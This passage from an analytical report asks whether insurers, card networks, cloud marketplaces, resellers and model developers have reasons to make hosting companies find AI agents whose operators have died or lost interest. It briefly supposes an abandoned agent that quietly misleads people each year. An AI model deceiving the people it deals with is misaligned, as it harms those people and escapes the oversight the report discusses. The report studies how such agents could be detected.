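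## Insurers, card networks and other platforms as sources of the incentive

Private companies can also set rules for a host. An insurer has a reason to do so if it covers claims from people harmed by the software of the host's customers, because it expects to pay some of those claims. It might charge more if the host never looks for abandoned accounts, or refuse to cover losses from software that nobody watches. It might also require checks before it sells the policy, or carry them out itself.

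### What an insurer adds to the host's own incentive

An insurer cares only about losses its policyholder would have to pay. In the worked example, it costs a host $1,553 to find an abandoned account that would do $5,000 of harm. If the host bears 10% of the harm, the search saves it $500. An insurer that covered this share would expect to pay $500 less in claims. If it normally adds 30% to expected claims for its own costs and profit, it could cut the premium by $650, less than half the cost of the search. With discounts calculated this way, a search would pay for itself once the host bore about 24% of the harm, compared with 31% without insurance.

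An insurer has no risk to price if a host bears none of the harm, and American hosts bear almost none of it for much of what an agent could do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft Californian report on advanced AI, makes the same point about AI companies: "Insurance likely will not work without liability."

The discount also depends on the insurer knowing whether the host searches. If the insurer can't tell, the host pays the same premium either way and has less reason to search than it had without insurance. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive. But if the deductible is $10,000, the insurer has no reason to care about a $5,000 loss, because the host pays all of it.

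Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. One of the more promising cases is a judgment-proof policyholder, which can't pay all the damages it might owe. For example, a small host with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of a $2 million claim could lose only its assets, so its expected loss would be $1,000 a year. An insurer that covered the whole claim would expect to lose $20,000 a year and would have a much stronger reason to demand precautions.

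But this host won't pay $20,000 to get rid of a risk it values at $1,000. It would buy the policy only if a law or a large customer required it. Trout concludes that governments would have to require insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI, but only for catastrophic risks. He sees much less potential in insuring small risks, and most abandoned agents are probably small risks individually.

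The operator's own insurer is even less likely to help. If the developer had professional liability cover, it probably paid only for claims made while the policy was in force, and it would have lapsed once she stopped renewing it. Business insurers often ask customers to answer questions at each renewal, so hers might notice that she had stopped responding long before her host did. But it would have no reason to tell the host, and it would owe nothing for what her agent did after the policy ended. An insurer is more likely to help when a company has forgotten one of its agents, because the company's policy is still running and the insurer could ask for a list of agents every year.

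### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the best available test of whether insurers make technology companies more careful. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that premium discounts would strongly influence which systems companies bought. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020), compared such predictions with several earlier studies and nine interviews with underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market.

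Studies found that insurers asked about security, but often superficially. In one study, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators did not factor in information security at all. Discounts for better security were small compared with its cost. Policies rarely required basic precautions such as installing software updates, partly because brokers steered customers to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. An insurer that required hosts to search for abandoned accounts could lose their business to competitors in the same way.

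Insurers also seldom checked whether customers kept their promises. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) identifies only one insurer that had refused a claim because the customer hadn't followed the security practices in its contract. Other insurers may have settled such disputes privately, but the paper infers that most never audited.

Then ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, caused heavy losses. Slides shown to the NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, quote an underwriter whose firm overhauled its approach after losing badly in 2020, though "not from real data". Insurers began scanning applicants' systems from outside. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits them with making it an industry standard to require a second proof of identity at login, known as multi-factor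 authentication.

Researchers have been more skeptical. *The Technologization of Insurance* (Talesh and Cunningham, 2021) found that insurers' new technology did little to improve customers' security and called its effect largely symbolic. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry. It expects them to price AI insurance the same way, because data on past losses are scarce and soon out of date, and few insurers have the expertise to judge whether an AI system is safe.

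Insurers have done more to limit the damage from attacks than to prevent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) observes that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent one. One reason, according to a theoretical model published by GARP, an association of risk managers, is that insured companies work harder to limit losses after an incident but take less trouble to avoid one. Searching for abandoned accounts is preventive work, the kind insurers have been worst at encouraging.

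The industry's own account is more favourable. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, describes insurers that make certain security measures a condition of cover and reduce the deductible for customers who follow their advice. Its summary of the same research (Geneva Association, 2026) cites a global study in which 92% of the incidents customers reported as possible claims were covered. This suggests that cyber policies are worth having, but it is little evidence of whether they prevent losses.

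Insurers started asking about multi-factor authentication after they had paid for ransomware attacks it might have stopped. If they began paying for harm by abandoned agents, they could just as easily ask a host whether it writes to customers who haven't logged in for two years. Until then, a host that does so will probably get no credit for it.

### What an insurer's scan can find

Some insurers check their customers' systems themselves instead of relying on the customers' answers. According to Coalition's *Cyber Insurance and Data Part 1*, the company, a specialist cyber insurer, regularly scans every policyholder's systems and warns them about insecure services it finds. Coalition's staff write in the Geneva Association's report that 45% of its ransomware claims in 2024 began with a break-in through a virtual private network and another 18% through remote desktop software. Both let employees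 reach a company's systems from elsewhere, and both are visible from the internet.

An abandoned agent may not be reachable from the internet. The developer's agent collects mail and calls a model, and it can do both without accepting incoming connections. A scan might find old software on her machine, which is a sign of neglect, but it has no access to the host's record of when she last logged in.

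The results insurers claim for their scans are hard to interpret. Coalition's *2024 Cyber Claims Report* says that businesses that strengthened their security and worked with their insurers were generally more secure, but careful businesses are also more likely to cooperate with an insurer. InsurTech Insights' *Coalition Finds Over Half of Cyber Insurance Claims Originate in Email Inboxes* reports that companies with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. That figure helps Coalition decide whom to warn, but it doesn't show how many claims the warnings prevented.

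Another insurer, Corvus, claimed that its scans had cut ransomware claims by 65%, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Cyber insurer’s security scans reduced ransomware claims by 65%*, a brief repost of a news story. The figure compares ransomware's share of all claims, 26%, with its share among new policies, 9%. That share can fall just because other claims rise. An insurer that went from 26 ransomware claims out of 100 to 26 out of 289 could report the same improvement without having prevented any. The new customers may also have differed from the old ones. To measure the effect properly, an insurer would have to warn a random half of the customers with a problem and compare their later claims with those of the other half.

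### AI exclusions and dedicated cover

While researchers debated whether insurance could make AI safer, many insurers began to exclude AI from their coverage. According to the law firm Fenwick, older cyber and technology policies could cover losses from AI without mentioning it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes much of the standard wording American insurers use, and in January 2026 its new AI exclusions for general liability policies became available.

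*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, describes three of the forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies for finished products and completed work. The forms are optional for insurers, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

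Many insurers have chosen to exclude generative AI from their policies. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. These are records of insurers' filings with state regulators, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover.

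The forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could apply very broadly. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that an insurer may dispute a claim if AI played any part in causing the loss. The insurer Berkley goes further and excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

This wording doesn't distinguish an agent with an attentive operator from one whose operator is dead, so an insurer that has excluded both has no reason to find out which it is dealing with. The exclusions may slightly strengthen a host's own motive to look for abandoned customers, because the host must now pay alone for any harm by a customer's agent for which it is liable. But general liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, and an agent on a rented server is more likely to cause financial loss. A host would look to its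 technology errors-and-omissions policy to cover that loss, and those policies have their own terms.

New companies are selling insurance for the risks that the exclusions remove. An Institute for Law & AI post, written by an employee of one of these companies, lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. According to Big I, Testudo's policy covers third parties' financial losses from an AI system's mistakes, as well as defamation, copyright claims, injuries and leaked data. These are close to the harms an abandoned agent might cause.

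But Testudo is aiming at businesses that build other companies' AI into their work. It said it would not yet insure AI developers or companies that sell AI as a service, which would seem to rule out inference providers. It also promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to sell, but Testudo will probably not discover when a customer's agent no longer has an operator. Such a policy could compensate victims of a forgotten company agent without making the agent much more likely to be found.

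### The vacancy clause in home insurance

A standard American home insurance form, Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3 Special Form* (2010), doesn't cover vandalism if the house has been "vacant for more than 60 consecutive days immediately before the loss". An insurer could write a similar clause for unattended agents, perhaps withholding cover if no human has logged in for a year.

The clause depends on a distinction much like the one between abandoned and unattended software. The home insurer Openly's *Vacancy Guidelines* define a house as vacant only if both the people and their belongings are gone. A furnished holiday home is classed as unoccupied and stays covered. The furniture suggests that the owner means to come back. For a server, an insurer would need another sign, such as a named contact who answers messages.

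However, the vacancy clause doesn't require anyone to look at the house. The insurer can collect premiums for years and ask about vacancy only after a claim. PropertyCasualty360's *Vacancy, Occupancy and Vandalism* (2018) discusses a house damaged by a firebomb, where the finding on vacancy depended on whether the house had held furniture and bedding or only appliances. Under the standard form, mortgage lenders are also expected to report a change in occupancy, but only one "of which the mortgagee is aware", so a lender can comply without ever visiting. A host would be in much the same position as that lender.

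An insurer that happens to learn of a vacancy can sometimes act sooner by cancelling the policy, which protects the insurer but does not get the house occupied. PropertyCasualty360's *Special Provisions* (2008), an archived guide to state rules, lists more than 60 consecutive days of vacancy among the grounds for cancellation.

Other clauses do more to prevent damage. The same ISO form covers frozen pipes only if the owner took reasonable care to keep the heating on or shut off the water. Specialist policies for empty buildings often require regular visits. A policy covering an AI agent could require the operator to set an end date for the agent or name someone to check on it. Such terms would influence operators while they were still attentive, which is the only time an insurer can influence them. If the developer had set her agent to stop unless she renewed it each year, it would have stopped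 after her death without anyone having to discover that she had died.

### How card networks carry payments past an expiry date

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard aren't liable for what a customer's agent does, but they control the card payments the agent depends on. When a card is replaced, the customer has to choose whether to keep paying for a service, and Einav and colleagues used this forced choice to measure inattention. The choice disappears when the networks update card details automatically.

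Visa's Account Updater and Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater keep payments going after a bank replaces a card. The bank sends the new number and expiry date to the network, and merchants that use the service check their stored cards against these records before charging them. Networks also offer tokens, substitute card numbers that a merchant can keep using after the bank replaces the card behind them. These services prevent a live customer's server from going down because the customer forgot to update their card details, but they also remove one of the few events that would have stopped the dead developer's agent.

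If her bank learns that she has died and closes the account, the network's updater can also send the host notice of the closure, without the reason. The host will see an ordinary payment problem, ask for another card and eventually suspend the service. So updating keeps an expired card from stopping the payments, but they can still stop if the bank learns of the death.

The card networks' rules for recurring payments mostly protect customers who read their messages. A merchant needs the cardholder's consent to store the card and must stop charging after a cancellation. Since 2020, Visa has required a reminder before a free or cheap trial turns into a full-price subscription. Mastercard's rules, revised in 2022, call for a reminder before each charge when a subscription bills every six months or less often, but neither network makes the merchant wait for a reply before charging the card.

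India's central bank comes closer to requiring evidence that the customer is still there. Since 2021 it has required banks to notify cardholders a day before a recurring payment. Cardholders must also approve most payments above a limit, now 15,000 rupees (less than $200), with an extra security step. Charges for a server with AI chips would quickly exceed that limit, but a $10 virtual machine would fall well below it.

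A card network could add a gentler check. When a bank posts a new card, the holder usually has to activate it, but stored payments can often continue even if nobody does. The network could hold back the update to stored card details until the holder had activated the card or used it in person. Most living customers would pass this check without noticing, and a dead customer would fail it. The check would happen only every few years, and it would miss a former employee's agent if it was billed to a company card that colleagues still use. But it would cost the host almost nothing and flag far fewer living customers than a check for a year without logins.

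Card networks can impose such a rule. Woods and Moore contrast insurers with the card networks, whose security standard merchants must follow or risk losing the ability to take cards. The networks enforce the standard together, so a merchant can't switch to a more lenient one. Even so, investigators have found that nearly every company that suffered a major card theft was in breach of the standard, so a strong threat doesn't guarantee compliance between incidents.

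Card networks seem to have little reason to press hosts to look for abandoned accounts. They earn fees on each payment, including payments from these accounts. They penalise merchants whose customers dispute too many charges, but absent customers don't dispute any, so a host with many of them will look slightly better to Visa.

### Marketplaces, resellers and model developers

Other companies may stand between an inference provider and the person paying for its model. Each has only some of the information about the customer, and most earn more when usage rises.

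A cloud marketplace lets a cloud company's customers buy software and model access from other firms on the same bill. The cloud company can see logins and payments across the whole account, while the seller may see little more than a customer number and a record of use. The cloud company could require sellers to report customers who never respond, and its terms already let it close accounts. But it usually takes a percentage of each sale, which gives it one more source of income from an absent customer.

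Resellers such as OpenRouter offer many developers' models through a single account and typically charge a fee or a markup. The company running the model receives requests from the reseller and may not know which customer sent them, so it can't tell whether that customer ever logs in. The reseller can tell, and it can also see whether a person or an automatic top-up bought the last batch of credit, which is a useful clue that the others lack. But prepayment protects the reseller from unpaid bills, so it has no financial reason to use the clue.

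Developers also license their models to cloud companies, which run them for their own customers, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. The developer is paid for the use but often sees none of the requests, because cloud companies promise business customers privacy. The developer can require the cloud company to pass on its misuse rules, and in principle it could also require somebody to confirm each account every two years. No major developer appears to require this confirmation.

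A developer has an advantage over the others because when it retires a model, every agent that depends on that version starts to fail, on whichever cloud it runs, until someone changes the settings. Retirement therefore works like an expiring card, but some services offer an equivalent of the card updater. They let customers use a general model name that always points to the latest version, or move them to a newer model automatically when the old one is retired. An abandoned agent with such a setting can keep running through one retirement after another.

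Bad publicity may also hurt the developer more, because news reports about a misbehaving agent tend to name the model. This gives the developer a reason to care about serious incidents, but an agent that quietly misleads a few people each year is unlikely to make the news.

### When the agent is the customer

Newer payment systems let agents buy computing without a person completing the checkout. With x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a server answers an agent's request with a price, the agent pays in digital currency, and the server delivers what the agent requested. A host or inference provider that sells this way may not need the customer's name, card or password.

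This could shorten the life of an agent with no income. If its wallet holds $500 and it spends $20 a month, it will stop after 25 months unless someone adds money, whereas card payments could continue for much longer if an inattentive owner forgot the subscription. An agent that covers its own costs would not run out of money in this way.

The effect on the seller's incentive to look for absent operators is clearer. Services of this kind weaken it, even if some of the agents they serve run out of money sooner. If none of its customers ever log in, the seller can't use the absence of a human to pick out an abandoned account. It also has nobody to write to and no second contact. Looking for absent operators would mean questioning the customers it set out to attract.

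In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes that let an AI agent pay with a token linked to a cardholder, who can limit what it spends. If these permissions expired unless the cardholder renewed them, an agent would lose its ability to pay soon after it lost its operator. The networks would have to make renewal compulsory, because customers may well choose permissions with no end date if they can.

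### Who could make a host act

A company could give hosts an incentive to look for abandoned agents only if it could tell that the operator had gone, would lose money if the agent caused harm, and had some way to make the host act.

| Company | Sees the signal? | Bears the loss? | Can compel action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's insurer | Only what the host reports or a scan reveals | Only if the host is liable, and only above the deductible | Yes, as a condition of cover, but a competitor may ask for less |
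| Operator's insurer | Perhaps, when nobody renews the policy | Not after the policy lapses | Over the operator, but not the host |
| Card-issuing bank | Often learns of a death, and knows if nobody activates a new card | Sometimes, if the estate can't repay a credit card | Can stop the payments |
| Card network | Closed and replaced cards, but no logins | No | Yes, through its rules for merchants |
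| Cloud marketplace | Yes, if it also runs the account | Rarely | Yes, over sellers and customers |
| Model reseller | Logins, requests and top-ups | Rarely, if customers prepay | Can end its own service |
| Licensing developer | Very little | Mainly through bad publicity | Yes, through its licence or by retiring the model |
| Service selling to agents | Payments and requests, but no sign of a human | Rarely | Can refuse further payments |

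The bank that issued the card comes closest to passing all three tests. If a cardholder dies with too little money to repay her credit card, the bank loses whatever the host has charged to the card, so it has its own reason to block the card promptly. It can do so without knowing that an agent exists and without the host's cooperation. But the bank is concerned with the unpaid balance rather than harm to strangers, and it loses that reason to act if the payments come from a debit card whose account still has money. The bank also doesn't help when the operator is alive and has merely lost interest, or when an employer keeps paying the bill.
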